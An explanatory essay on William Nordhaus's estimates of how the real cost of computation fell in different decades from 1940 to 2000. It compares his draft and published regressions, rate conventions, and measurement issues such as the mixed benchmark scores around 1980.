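# Why Computing Improved at Different Speeds in Different Decades, 1940 to 2000

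## What does it mean to say that computing got cheaper by 30 or 80 percent a year?

Electronic computers appeared in the 1940s, and for the rest of the century the amount of computation a dollar could buy grew by roughly half each year. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and concluded that no other good or service on record has improved so fast.

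Growth was about 60 percent a year in the 1940s and 1950s, about 30 percent or less in the 1960s and 1970s, and about 80 percent from 1980 to the end of the century. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies hardware trends, also gives the last two figures, which come from earlier versions of Nordhaus's work. Nordhaus tried to establish when the slow stretch began and ended and what caused it, but wrote that he could do neither.

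Performance per dollar is how much computation one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The real cost of computation is its inverse, the inflation-adjusted price of a fixed amount of computation, so when performance per dollar doubles, the real cost halves.

### The machines

A digital computer is a large collection of switches, and the early generations are named after the kind of switch they used. Relay computers, built mostly from 1939 to the late 1940s, used electromagnets to pull metal contacts together. The Harvard Mark I of 1944 worked this way and did about three additions a second. Vacuum-tube computers switched currents inside sealed glass tubes, with no moving parts. ENIAC, which began work in 1946, did 5,000 additions a second. Tubes ran hot and failed often. The transistor, invented at Bell Labs in 1947, does the same job in a small piece of semiconductor, and computer makers adopted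 it in the second half of the 1950s.

Around 1959 engineers learned to make several transistors, and the wiring between them, on a single chip, called an integrated circuit. Integrated circuits spread through the computer industry during the 1960s and early 1970s. In 1971 Intel released the 4004, the first microprocessor, which put a whole processor (the part of a computer that carries out instructions) on one chip. Nordhaus's list of technologies has no separate stage for integrated circuits and goes straight from transistors (1956 to 1979 in his sample) to microprocessors (1971 onward).

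Computers are also classified by size, price and customer. Mainframes were large central machines with their own staff, which a company or university shared among many users. The standard example is IBM's System/360 family, on sale from 1965, whose models cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. Minicomputers, from the 1960s, were small and cheap enough for a single laboratory or department. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its PDP-8 for about $21,000 in 1965. Microcomputers are built around a microprocessor. They include hobbyist kits such as the MITS Altair in the mid-1970s, followed by the Apple II in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981.

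These classes of computer overlapped for decades. A buyer in 1981 could choose among all of them, at very different prices per unit of work, so any figure for the cost of computing that year depends on which machines it includes.

### The price of a machine and the cost of a computation

The price tag is a poor guide to what computing costs. A machine works for years, so each hour of use should bear only a slice of the purchase price, and someone also has to run the machine. Nordhaus handled this with a standard formula from capital accounting. He charged the owner 10 percent of the machine's price each year for the money tied up in it (a real interest rate) and another 10 percent for its loss of value. He spread that charge over 2,000 hours of use a year, about 40 hours a week. Then he added an estimate of running costs:

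cost per computation = [(0.10 + 0.10) × price ÷ 2,000 + running cost per hour] ÷ computations per hour

A $10,000 machine therefore costs $1 an hour before counting the cost of running it. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), a draft of the same study, lists the results for each machine. Three of them, in 1996 dollars, show how much price and cost can differ. A unit of computation here is roughly equivalent to adding twenty million pairs of nine-digit numbers.

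| Machine | Year | Price when new | Price in 1996 dollars | Cost per unit, purchase only | Cost per unit, with running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600 (scientific mainframe) | 1964 | $7.5 million | $32.1 million | 2.5 cents | 2.6 cents |
| PDP-8 (minicomputer) | 1965 | $21,000 | $88,300 | 8.2 cents | 45 cents |
| IBM PC (microcomputer) | 1981 | $3,500 | $5,610 | 0.08 cents | 0.10 cents |

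The CDC 6600 cost about 360 times as much as the PDP-8, yet it did the same work for about one-seventeenth of the cost. Running costs were trivial for the CDC 6600 but made up more than four-fifths of the total for the PDP-8. In real terms, the IBM PC cost about a sixteenth as much as the PDP-8, but a unit of its computation cost about 1/460 as much, so tracking only machine prices would miss most of the change.

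Some of the numbers in the formula are guesses. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), an earlier draft, Nordhaus assumed that machines lose 30 percent of their value each year, against 10 percent in the published paper. The choice has little effect on growth rates, because a higher charge on every machine raises the capital cost by the same proportion in 1950 and in 1990. Using one rate for all years would distort the comparison only if machines in one period lost value faster, or stood idle longer, than machines in another.

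### Three ways to state one rate

Suppose performance per dollar rises by a fraction *g* in a year. This is the annual growth rate. A fixed job now costs 1/(1+*g*) of what it cost before, so its cost has fallen by

*d* = *g*/(1+*g*)

which is the annual rate of decline. Economists often use a third version, the logarithmic rate, ln(1+*g*), the change over the year in the natural logarithm of performance per dollar.

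With growth of 80 percent a year, a dollar buys 1.8 times as much computation as it did a year ago. A job that used to cost $1 now costs 1/1.8 dollars, or about 56 cents, a decline of 44 percent. An economist may well report the same change as "58.8 percent", because the natural logarithm of 1.8 is 0.588.

| Annual growth | Annual decline in cost | Logarithmic rate | Years for a tenfold gain | Gain over 20 years |
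|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 0.262 | 8.8 | 190-fold |
| 50% | 33% | 0.405 | 5.7 | 3,300-fold |
| 80% | 44% | 0.588 | 3.9 | 127,000-fold |
| 100% | 50% | 0.693 | 3.3 | 1,050,000-fold |

The same improvement can be stated as growth in computing per dollar, as a decline in the cost of computing, or as a logarithmic rate. At the rates common elsewhere in economics, the three are nearly equal. Growth of 3 percent, for example, is a decline of 2.9 percent and a logarithmic rate of 0.0296. At the speeds of computing they differ widely, and the decline rate makes differences look smaller. Growth rates of 30 and 80 percent are 50 points apart, but the corresponding declines of 23 and 44 percent are only 21 points apart.

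Logarithmic rates can be added across years, whereas growth rates have to be multiplied, and the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of cost is the logarithmic rate. Nordhaus used them throughout the 2007 paper for reasons like these. But sources mix the three kinds of rate, sometimes under misleading labels. The 2001 draft has a table of changes in the cost of computation, headed "average annual rate of change", that lists a fall of 63.3 for the 1980s. That number is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to growth of 88 percent a year, or about 560-fold over the decade. Reading it as a growth rate would give 135-fold, and reading it as a 63.3 percent fall in cost every year, as the heading suggests, would give more than 22,000-fold.

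In the 2002 draft, Nordhaus added footnotes warning against confusing rates of decline with rates of growth, and he converted his decade table to annual growth. Readers can still confuse the two when they compare figures from different authors. A 44 percent annual decline in the cost of computing in one source looks similar to 45 percent annual growth in computing per dollar in another, but the first is nearly twice as fast. Treating them as equivalent can make a steady pace look like a slowdown or hide a real one.

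### What the gap amounts to

The slow and fast periods each lasted about twenty years. Over twenty years, performance per dollar rises about 190-fold at 30 percent a year (1.3 to the 20th power). At 80 percent a year it rises about 127,000-fold, which is about 670 times as much.

A calculation that cost $1,000 at the start would cost a little over $5 after twenty years at 30 percent a year, and less than one cent at 80 percent. Twenty years of improvement at 30 percent equals just under nine years at 80 percent. AI Impacts states its rates as the number of years a tenfold gain takes, a measure that cannot be confused with a decline. A tenfold gain takes 8.8 years at 30 percent and 3.9 years at 80 percent.

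Even 30 percent a year is fast by ordinary standards, since hardly any industry has kept up such a rate for two decades. It was a slowdown only compared with the decades before and after.

### Real and nominal prices

A nominal price is the figure on the invoice. A real price corrects for the general rise in prices, so that a dollar has the same purchasing power in every year. Dividing one plus the inflation rate by the fraction of the nominal cost that remains gives the factor by which real performance per dollar grew. In Nordhaus's example, the nominal cost falls by 32 percent while other prices rise by 6 percent. The factor is 1.06/0.68, or 1.56, so real performance per dollar grew by 56 percent.

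Correcting for inflation affects comparisons between decades because inflation was uneven too. In the 1950s the correction hardly matters. The 2001 draft has computing costs falling at a logarithmic rate of 42.4 percent a year in real terms and 41.2 percent in nominal terms. For the inflationary 1970s, the same draft has 31.2 percent real and 22.8 percent nominal, or about 37 and 26 percent as growth rates. Nordhaus later revised the real figure for that decade downward. Nominal prices therefore make progress in the 1970s look slower than it was. The choice of inflation measure matters less. Nordhaus used consumer prices in 2001 and the GDP deflator, a broader price index for the whole economy, in the later versions.

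### Performance measures and quality-adjusted price indexes

All the figures so far come from measuring how quickly a machine completes a standard task, called a benchmark, and dividing that speed by the cost of owning and running the machine. Government statisticians mostly use a different method. They have to track the price of "a computer" even though computers change every year, so they use a quality-adjusted price index, which economists call a hedonic index.

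The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the US consumer price index, explains the method with men's shirts. A regression on many shirts and their prices gives a value for each characteristic, such as long sleeves, and these values add up to the price of the shirt. For computers the Bureau uses the same form, a base price plus an amount for each characteristic. Suppose this year's desktop sells for $1,000, as last year's did, but has extra memory that the regression values at $150. The statistician subtracts the $150 and records a 15 percent fall in price. The older practice was to compare the prices of whole machines, and Nordhaus notes that the US national accounts did this for computers until December 1985.

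A quality-adjusted index can account for memory, storage and other features that a pure speed test leaves out. Its weakness, in Nordhaus's view, is that it usually prices a computer's features rather than its performance, which he compares to judging the price of a Mozart recording by the wages of musicians and the cost of violins. If an extra unit of memory speeds up real work by more or less than its market price implies, the index will be inaccurate. The regression that the statistical agency designed for desktop computers in 1999 included clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its work, but no benchmark results.

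Performance measures have the opposite fault, because they treat the price of the whole machine as the cost of computation. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, of which the Intel processor accounted for $218 and the disk drive, case, software and other parts the rest. A PDP-8 in 1965 had few such extras. Nordhaus calculated that if computation made up the whole of a 1965 machine and a quarter of a 2005 one, leaving out the extras would raise the rate at which real cost fell over those forty years from 45 to 48 percent a year. This modest correction would widen the gap between his performance figures and the quality-adjusted indexes, which generally show computer prices falling more slowly.

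## How fast did computing improve in each decade from 1940 to 2000?

Nordhaus estimated computing's growth decade by decade in drafts of July 2001, September 2001 and March 2002, and in the article published in 2007. In all four versions, growth slowed at some point between 1960 and 1985 and then sped up, but the slow years differ. The familiar rate of under 30 percent a year for both the 1960s and the 1970s matches the drafts much better than the published article.

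### From a machine to a data point

Each observation in the series is one machine, with a date, a price and a score for computing power. Nordhaus's July 2001 draft covered 107 devices, many of them from lists that Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had compiled for books about machine intelligence. Nordhaus asked how they had got the figures for the oldest machines but received no useful answer. He and Eric Weese of Yale then found at least partial performance data for ten of the 18 earliest devices. By March 2002 the list had grown to 187 devices, and the two had consulted army surveys of computers, company histories and old trade publications. The 2007 article covers 253 devices and uses 235 observations in its regression.

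The sources often conflict, and the notes to the March 2002 draft show how Nordhaus chose between them. Estimates of the cost of EDSAC, which Cambridge University built in 1949, ranged from £2,500 to $1 million, and he kept Moravec's figure of $100,000 because he had nothing better. For the CDC 6600 of 1964, one source gave $1 million and another $7 million to $8 million, and he used $7.5 million. At $1 million, its computation would have cost about 0.4 cents a unit instead of 2.6 cents. One such error would hardly change a trend line through 187 points, but it could have a larger effect on the estimate for a single decade, because the March 2002 list has only 20 machines from the 1960s and 29 from the 1970s.

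Scoring the machines was harder than pricing them, because no single test program ran on both ENIAC and a Pentium. Nordhaus scored different generations by different methods and then matched the scales. For many early computers he used a formula of Moravec's that treats computing as the production of information. An operation delivers more information when the machine works on longer numbers, and slightly more when it can draw on a larger memory. In March 2002 the formula was:

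computer power = 0.05 × [6 + log₂(memory) + word length] ÷ [(7 × add time + multiply time) ÷ 8]

Word length is the number of binary digits the machine handles at once, memory is in bits, and times are in seconds. The divisor is the average time of one operation in a program that does seven additions for every multiplication. The 0.05 puts the results on the same scale as later benchmark ratings.

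The Manchester Mark I of 1949 had 40-bit words and 5,120 bits of memory, and it did 550 additions or 100 multiplications a second. The first bracket is 6 + 12.3 + 40 = 58.3. The average operation takes (7/550 + 1/100) ÷ 8 = 0.00284 seconds. Dividing 58.3 by 0.00284 and multiplying by 0.05 gives about 1,026 units of computer power, the score in Nordhaus's list.

This result does not fit his verbal definition of one unit as the ability to add twenty nine-digit numbers in a second, because a machine that does 550 additions a second could not then score 1,026. In the machine list, one unit is roughly one addition a second, within a factor of two, so the unit of computation in the table of machine costs above is closer to one million additions than to twenty million. The error changes the absolute cost of computing in every year but not the growth rates.

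Kenneth Knight of RAND, an American research institute, had published another set of scores in the 1960s. He timed five kinds of operation and weighted them by how often they occurred in real work: 100 scientific problems on two IBM machines and nine commercial programs on a third. Nordhaus summarised the result in March 2002 as:

Knight's score ≈ 10⁶ × √{[(word length − 7) × memory] ÷ [calculation time + input-output time]}

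Knight's score includes the time a machine spends reading and writing data, which Moravec's leaves out, and it puts far more weight on memory. Doubling the memory of the Manchester machine adds 1 to a total of 58.3 in Moravec's formula, a gain of under 2 percent. In Knight's formula as given here, the same change adds 41 percent.

Knight's formula includes a square root in the March 2002 version but not in the 2007 article, so at least one version is wrong. The March 2002 version looks odd because a machine twice as fast in every respect would gain only 41 percent in power. The discrepancy probably didn't affect the data, because Nordhaus seems to have taken Knight's scores from the published articles and rescaled them. In 2007 he also halved the weight on word length in Moravec's formula. For many machines of the 1950s to 1970s in the March 2002 list, the score is an average of Moravec's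 and Knight's.

Nordhaus could use benchmarks for later machines. Dhrystone, a short test program from 1984, imitates the routine work of system software. By convention, the Digital VAX 11/780, a 1978 minicomputer, is rated at one MIPS (a million instructions per second), and other machines are rated relative to it. From 1993 the scores come from the SPEC suites, sets of demanding programs that in the 2000 edition included chess, data compression and a crash simulation. A trend line from 1960 to 1990 therefore combines several different measures.

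The last step converts power into cost using the formula from the previous section. The yearly depreciation charge fell from 30 percent in July 2001 to 20 percent in March 2002 and 10 percent in 2007.

The text accompanying the March 2002 machine list gives interest of 10 percent and depreciation of 20 percent, which make a yearly charge of 30 percent, but the capital costs in the list work out to 20 percent of the price. The Manchester Mark I, for example, cost $2.84 million in 1996 dollars. A fifth of that, spread over 2,000 hours, is $284 an hour, or 7.9 cents a second. The machine delivered about 1,000 units of computing power, so a million units cost $77 a second, the figure in the list. Running costs bring the total to $81. Like the choice of depreciation rate, the discrepancy has little effect on growth rates.

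### Fitting a line that can bend

On a chart with years along the bottom and the logarithm of real cost up the side, the Manchester Mark I is one point, at 1949 and ln(81), or 4.4. If cost had always fallen at the same percentage rate, the points would scatter around one straight line. Nordhaus wanted to know whether the slope changed, so he fitted a line that could bend at the start of every decade, which is the trend-break regression:

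ln(cost) = a + b × year + c₁₉₄₀ × (years since 1940) + c₁₉₅₀ × (years since 1950) + … + c₁₉₉₀ × (years since 1990)

Each "years since" term is zero until its date and then rises by one a year. The slope before 1940 is therefore *b*, and the coefficient on each "years since" term is the change in slope at its break year. A decade's rate is the sum of *b* and every coefficient up to that point, so the rate between 1940 and 1950 is *b* plus the 1940 coefficient.

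The March 2002 coefficients are 0.015 for the year, −0.526 for 1940, 0.0499 for 1950, 0.197 for 1960, 0.0113 for 1970, −0.279 for 1980 and −0.055 for 1990. For the 1960s:

0.015 − 0.526 + 0.0499 + 0.197 = −0.264

The logarithm of cost fell by 0.264 a year. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of e to the power 0.264, or 1.302, which is growth of 30.2 percent. Nordhaus's table has 30.3, presumably from unrounded coefficients. To reach the 1980s, add the next two changes in slope:

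−0.264 + 0.0113 − 0.279 = −0.532

That gives a factor of 1.702, or growth of 70.2 percent, compared with 70.3 percent in his table. The 1970 coefficient is close to zero, so in this version the growth rate was about the same in the 1970s as in the 1960s. The main changes in the growth rate came in 1960, when it fell, and in 1980, when it rose.

Two features of the method make the rates for individual decades less reliable. The segments have to meet at the break years, so the rates for neighbouring decades are not independent. If the machines dated around 1970 happen to be cheap for their power, they pull the line down at 1970, which makes the 1960s look faster and the 1970s slower. Nordhaus also set the break years by the calendar, so if progress changed pace in 1984, a line that can bend only in 1980 and 1990 would spread the change over the 1980s.

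### The estimates side by side

The table converts the July 2001 and 2007 figures from logarithmic rates. The break years are the dates when one row ends and the next begins.

| Period | July 2001 draft | March 2002 draft | Period | 2007 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 76% | 66.8% | 1945–1955 | 57% |
| 1950–1960 | 53% | 58.7% | 1955–1965 | 53% |
| 1960–1970 | 21% | 30.3% | 1965–1975 | 44% |
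| 1970–1980 | 37% | 28.8% | 1975–1985 | 24% |
| 1980–1990 | 88% | 70.3% | 1985–1995 | 110% |
| 1990–2001 | 83% | 80.0% | 1995–2006 | 84% |

The rates in Nordhaus's prose are easy to misread. The text of his July 2001 draft gives the decade rates as 50, 41, 17, 23, 59 and 58 percent, but these are logarithmic rates from his column for current prices, which are not corrected for inflation. In March 2002 he wrote that the real cost of computation declined by "only" 30 percent a year between 1960 and 1980, but 30 percent is the growth rate of performance per dollar.

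### Where the slow years fall

In the July 2001 estimates, the 1960s are the slowest decade by a wide margin. In the March 2002 estimates, the 1960s and 1970s are about equally slow. In the 2007 estimates, the slowest period is 1975 to 1985, and the figure for 1965 to 1975, 44 percent, is much closer to that of the 1950s than to a slump.

In 2007 Nordhaus wrote that the only slow period was "during the 1970s", at "only 22 percent per year!", but that is the logarithmic rate for 1975 to 1985, half of which lies in the 1980s. The dating affects which events coincide with the slowdown. By the March 2002 estimates, the IBM PC arrived in 1981 just after progress in computing had sped up, but by the 2007 estimates it arrived in the middle of the slowest ten years since the war.

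Part of the disagreement comes from where analysts place the breaks between periods. If growth had run at 30 percent a year until 1985 and at 110 percent from then on, an analyst who averaged over 1975–1985 and 1985–1995 would report exactly those rates. An analyst who averaged the same data over calendar decades would report 30 percent for the 1970s and about 65 percent for the 1980s, and would conclude that the recovery began in 1980.

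Converting the 2007 estimates to calendar decades removes this effect. Adding up each version's logarithmic rates over the same years gives these averages:

| Years | July 2001 draft | March 2002 draft | 2007 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1960 | 60% | 61% | 56% |
| 1960s | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| 1970s | 37% | 29% | 34% |
| 1980s | 88% | 70% | 62% |
| 1990s | 83% | 80% | 97% |
| 1960–1985 | 39% | 37% | 37% |

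Computing improved slowly in the 1970s by every estimate, at 29 to 37 percent. The main disagreement is over the 1960s, for which estimates range from 21 to 48 percent. In the 2007 figures, improvement in the 1960s was only a little slower than in the 1950s.

In all three versions, performance per dollar rose by a factor of between 2,500 and 3,600 from 1960 to 1985, or 37 to 39 percent a year, well below the rate of the fifteen years before 1960. The versions differ much more for 1960 to 1980, with gains of about 150-fold, 180-fold and 930-fold. The evidence for a slow period is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its dates. The versions share many of the same machines, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

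It is also unclear how much of the change between the 2002 and 2007 estimates came from the new break years, because Nordhaus also altered the sample, the Moravec formula and the depreciation rate, and the published tables do not separate the effects. The slowdown does not seem to have influenced his choice of 1945, 1955 and so on. He tested for the single year in which the long-run trend bent most sharply and got 1944, when electronic computing was taking off, which fits a grid that starts in 1945. He gave no best-fitting year for the slowdown.

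### Where "under 30" and "about 80" come from

The wording of the two familiar growth rates comes from a survey by AI Impacts, which puts growth at "less than 30%" in the 1960s and 1970s and "around 80%" since 1980. The survey cites a 2001 paper by Nordhaus and refers to a chart of growth by period. Its charts evidently come from the September 2001 draft, a 53-page paper that Nordhaus posted on SSRN, a repository for working papers. They plot growth and use the unit "million standardized operations per second", whereas the July draft plots rates of decline and measures power in "MIPS-equivalents".

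The September wording fits the drafts before and after it when growth is averaged over 1960 to 1980. That average is 29 percent a year in the July 2001 estimates and just under 30 percent in those of March 2002. The wording does not hold for each decade separately, since the July draft gives 37 percent for the 1970s. The 2007 estimates put the 1960 to 1980 average at 41 percent a year. This is the better figure to use, or at least to quote alongside the older one, because it comes from the published version, which covers more machines.

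The 80 percent figure has held up better, with the three versions averaging 86, 75 and 78 percent a year from 1980 to 2000. The March 2002 text makes a slightly weaker claim about the date, putting growth at about 80 percent only "since 1990". In 2007 Nordhaus also gave a simpler split that doesn't separate out the slow decades. Growth was 45 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 90 percent a year after that (converted from his logarithmic rates of 37 and 64 percent). By this measure, the 1980s look more like a step up to a pace computing had never kept before than a recovery from a slump. The 2007 regression supports this reading, with growth of 110 percent a year from 1985 to 1995 and 57 percent in the first postwar decade.

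### Comparing typical machines instead

Nordhaus also estimated growth without a fitted line. He picked a few representative machines from around the start of each decade from 1950, took the geometric mean of their costs, and calculated the growth rate from one group to the next. In March 2002 this method gave 31 percent a year for the 1950s, 56 for the 1960s, 22 for the 1970s, 69 for the 1980s and 79 for the 1990s. By this measure, growth slowed only in the 1970s. The 1960s were faster than the 1950s, whereas the regression in the same paper shows them at half the speed of the 1950s.

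The July 2001 draft used the same method and got nearly the reverse. Its rates, converted from declines in cost, are 23 percent for the 1960s and 51 percent for the 1970s. The group costs show why:

| Machines around | Cost per unit, July 2001 (1998 dollars) | Cost per unit, March 2002 (1996 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $2.61 | $2.95 |
| 1970 | 40.6 cents | 3.2 cents |
| 1980 | 0.50 cents | 0.41 cents |

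The two drafts nearly agree about 1960 and 1980, but the later one puts the typical cost in 1970 lower by a factor of 13, which moves most of the twenty years' progress from the 1970s to the 1960s. A revision of this size is plausible. Among the machines that Nordhaus lists for 1969 and 1970, the cost of a unit of computing ranges from 3.2 cents for the Univac 1106 to 33 cents for the GE-635, though both were large machines priced at about $2 million. Which decade looks slow depends heavily on which of these machines represent 1970.

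The 1970 and 1980 groups also differ in the kinds of computer they contain. The typical machine of 1970 cost $788,000 in 1996 dollars, while that of 1980 cost $41,000 and had about a third of the power. Computation still became cheaper over the decade because price fell much faster than power. For the 1940s, the March 2002 table shows an improvement of only 25.5 percent a year, compared with 67 percent in the regression. Yet cost fell about 109-fold between the "1940" and "1950" groups, which over ten years would be an improvement of 60 percent a year. Nordhaus seems to have calculated the rate over the actual gap between the machines' dates, about twenty years, since many of the calculators in the earlier group were well over a decade old by 1950.

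For the 2007 article he replaced the hand-picked groups with medians, taking the middle value of all the devices in each decade. That removes the element of choice. Converted to annual growth, the rates between successive medians are 48 percent from the 1940s to the 1950s, 53 percent to the 1960s, 36 percent to the 1970s, 33 percent to the 1980s, 110 percent to the 1990s and 83 percent to the years 2000 to 2006. (Anyone who checks these against the article will find a median cost of $76.40 for the 1950s, higher than for the 1940s. The growth rates require about 76 cents, so the exponent is almost certainly a misprint.)

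The medians show a slowing from roughly 1965 to 1985, about five years later than Nordhaus's labels of 1960–1969 and 1970–1979. Each rate compares the median machine of one decade with that of the next, so it covers roughly the years from the middle of the first decade to the middle of the second. The medians agree with the 2007 regression for 1975 to 1985, but for 1965 to 1975 they give a somewhat slower rate than the regression's 44 percent.

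During the slow stretch, the median device of the 1980s was only twice as powerful as that of the 1970s, though its computation cost about a twelfth as much. The median device of the 1990s was about 270 times as powerful as that of the 1980s, and its computation cost less than a two-thousandth as much.

In 2007, Nordhaus left the slowdown as an open question and dated it to "the 1960–1979 subperiod". Those dates are doubtful, because the slowest ten years in his own regression ended in 1985.

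## How much of the slowdown comes from the way it was measured?

Nordhaus's figures could show a slow period even if computing actually improved at a constant rate. His sample might have too few machines, or machines too varied, to give a reliable rate for a single decade. He might also have scored machines from different years on different scales, misjudged what they cost to run, or let inflation distort the prices.

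Anyone can test these possibilities, because the March 2002 draft lists the score, price and cost of each machine. Nordhaus published some checks, including a comparison of benchmarks. The recalculations below use his list. All of them show the speed-up around 1980, and most show the slowdown before it, though its depth and dates vary.

### Scatter and sample size

Each change of slope in the regression has a standard error, which indicates how far the estimate would typically be off by chance. The t-value is the change divided by its standard error. If the slope had not changed, a t-value of 2 or more, in either direction, would occur about one time in twenty. The table lists the breaks that matter here. A positive change means the cost of computation began to fall more slowly.

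| Version | Break year | Change in slope (logarithmic) | Standard error | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 (187 machines) | 1960 | +0.197 | 0.104 | 1.89 |
| | 1970 | +0.011 | 0.099 | 0.11 |
| | 1980 | −0.279 | 0.087 | −3.20 |
| 2007 (235 observations) | 1965 | +0.062 | 0.098 | 0.63 |
| | 1975 | +0.147 | 0.078 | 1.88 |
| | 1985 | −0.527 | 0.083 | −6.33 |

In both versions the speed-up is clear and the slowdown is borderline. Nordhaus called the 1960 break statistically significant, but its t-value of 1.89 would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, just missing the usual 5 percent standard. In the July 2001 draft, which used 107 machines, even the speed-up is not firmly established. The t-value is 1.68 in absolute value for the 1980 break and 1.45 for the 1960 break.

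The small t-value for 1970, 0.11, does not show that the 1960s and 1970s were equally slow, because the standard error is large. If the 1960s rate is correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for growth in the 1970s runs from 6 to 56 percent a year.

The estimates are this loose because machines of the same date differed so much. A typical machine lies a factor of 3.5 above or below the March 2002 line, a gap equal to nearly five years of progress at 30 percent a year. In 1960, a unit of computation cost 25 cents on Digital's PDP-1 and $55.70 on the IBM 1620. Doubtful records add to the scatter. Nordhaus used a price of $28,000 for the PDP-11/20 minicomputer of 1970, but another source lists $5,200.

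With 20 machines for the 1960s and 29 for the 1970s, a few such cases can skew the result for a decade. The typical distance from the trend, a factor of 3.5, is an average over the whole period since 1857, and machines of the 1990s cluster around the trend much more tightly than earlier ones. Recalculated for the 1960s alone, the factor is about 5, so the published standard errors probably make the 1960 break look more certain than it is.

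But the 1960 t-value only tests whether the slope changed in that particular year. A cruder comparison, which doesn't depend on a break year, takes the geometric mean cost of all the machines in each decade and calculates the growth rate from one decade's average date to the next. Recalculated this way from the list, performance per dollar grew 51 percent a year from the 1950s to the 1960s, 26 percent from the 1960s to the 1970s, and 47 percent from the 1970s to the 1980s. The drop from 51 to 26 percent is between two and three standard errors, depending on how much scatter one allows each decade. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the slowdown, although the data don't show which year it began.

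Even this treats the list as a random sample of computers, but the list includes only machines for which Nordhaus could find a price and a speed. It also gives BRLESC, a computer built for the US Army's ballistics laboratory, the same weight as the IBM PC. Standard errors measure only the uncertainty from random sampling, so they would not reflect a consistent error in how he scored the machines.

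### A change of scale around 1980

The list does contain such an error, almost exactly at the 1980 break. Of the 29 machines from the 1970s, 16 have scores that Moravec worked out himself. The other 13 have a mixed score, the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the results from Moravec's formula and an index descended from Knight's. The last machine with a mixed score dates from 1979. From 1981, many machines have ratings that John McCallum compiled in *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, a table of processor speeds and prices.

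No machine in the list has a score on both the mixed scale and McCallum's, so a reader cannot check directly whether the two agree. The list also has no addition speeds for machines after 1979.

The VAX 11/780 of 1978 provides an indirect check. By convention it rates one MIPS, and Nordhaus wrote that he had set his scale to match, so it should score 1. It scored 1.00 in the July 2001 draft but has a mixed score of 6.38 in the March 2002 list.

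The same pattern appears in two nearly identical IBM mainframes. The 370/168 of 1974, with Moravec's own score, is listed at 8.88, and the 370/168-3 of 1975, with a mixed score, at 38.9. In IBM's earlier System/360 family, the model 75 cost three times as much as the model 65 but has about a third of its score, and only the model 65's score is mixed. The small 360/44 of 1966 also has a mixed score, which made it the cheapest source of computation in the list until 1974.

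Most of the excess seems to come from the Knight half of the mixture. *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), a Shape of Code blog post that re-examines Knight's data, counts 225 computers in his first paper and 63 in his second, which ends in 1967. According to the post, Knight based his scores on about thirty characteristics of each machine, such as the time it took for various arithmetic operations. For the 1970s, Nordhaus relied on data books by Montgomery Phister, who had continued the series for commercial work only.

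Nordhaus made two adjustments to join the series. He first connected Phister's figures to Knight's using a ratio of 0.84, the average ratio of the commercial index to the overall one in Knight's data for 1951 to 1966. He then compared the combined series with Moravec's, left out the outliers, and multiplied the combined series by the average ratio, 22.74. A single multiplier works only if the two measures grow at the same speed, but Knight's formula gives far more weight to memory than Moravec's measure does, and memories were growing fast.

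Moravec's formula and the Knight–Phister measure drifted far apart in the 1970s. Moravec's formula gives 2.5 for the VAX's listed speeds and memory, but the machine's mixed score is 6.38, so the Knight–Phister half must be about 16. All 13 mixed scores from the 1970s are higher than Moravec's formula alone would give, by 2.5 to 6.9 times and typically about 4. For the nine machines of the 1960s that allow the same comparison, the mixed scores roughly match the formula on average, though individual machines differ widely.

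Overrating a machine makes its computation look too cheap. If the machines just before 1980 are overrated and those just after it are not, the cost line falls too slowly around 1980. In the list, for example, a unit of computation cost 0.43 cents on the VAX 11/780 of 1978 and 1.19 cents on its faster successor, the 11/785, in 1985, so computation appears to have become nearly three times as expensive in seven years. Rescoring the 11/780 at 1 raises its cost to 2.8 cents, which turns the apparent rise into a fall of more than half.

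This problem affects only part of the sample, so its effect on the overall trend is smaller. If all 13 mixed scores were too high by as much as the VAX's, the average machine of the 1970s would look too cheap by a factor of about 2.3. Moravec's own scores continue through the change and cover 15 of the 31 machines from the 1980s, which limits how far the error can shift the trend line.

Two recalculations show how mixing scores affects the decade rates. One uses Moravec's formula to replace the mixed scores from 1950 to 1979 for the 28 machines for which the list has the necessary data. The other keeps only the machines that have one of Moravec's own scores, which are 43 of the 100 from 1950 to 1989. Both compare decade averages as before.

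| Growth per year | List as published | Moravec's formula in place of the mixture | Moravec's own scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1960s | 51% | 49% | 32% |
| 1960s to 1970s | 26% | 19% | 38% |
| 1970s to 1980s | 47% | 56% | 47% |

Replacing the mixed scores makes the slowdown deeper and the speed-up larger. Moravec's own scores show a steady acceleration with no slowdown, but that result depends on one computer. The group has only five machines from the 1950s and seven from the 1960s. Without the very expensive IBM 1620, the three growth rates become 39, 30 and 47 percent, and the slowdown reappears. This sample is too small to decide whether growth slowed in the 1960s. In every version, growth is faster from the 1970s to the 1980s than in the preceding interval.

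If Nordhaus carried the error over into the 2007 regression, it matters more there than in the March 2002 one. In the March 2002 regression the line can bend in 1980, close to the change of scale. The 2007 regression has one straight segment from 1975 to 1985, with the change of scale in the middle. Growth in that segment is 24 percent a year, the slowest since the war, and overrated machines at its start would have lowered the rate.

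The 2007 article suggests that he corrected at least the VAX's score. It rates the VAX at about 150 million times the power of a person calculating by hand and a 1.7 GHz Dell computer at 410 billion times, so the Dell is about 2,700 times as powerful as the VAX. A 1.7 GHz Dell scores 2,760 in the March 2002 list, so this ratio fits a VAX score of 1. With a VAX score of 6.38, the ratio would be about 430. The article also suggests that he had dropped the mixed scores for the late 1970s, because one table dates the use of Knight's formula to 1944–1972 and the text says that he used Knight's measure until around 1975. But the full list of scores is in a separate spreadsheet, so the article alone does not show whether he rescored the other machines.

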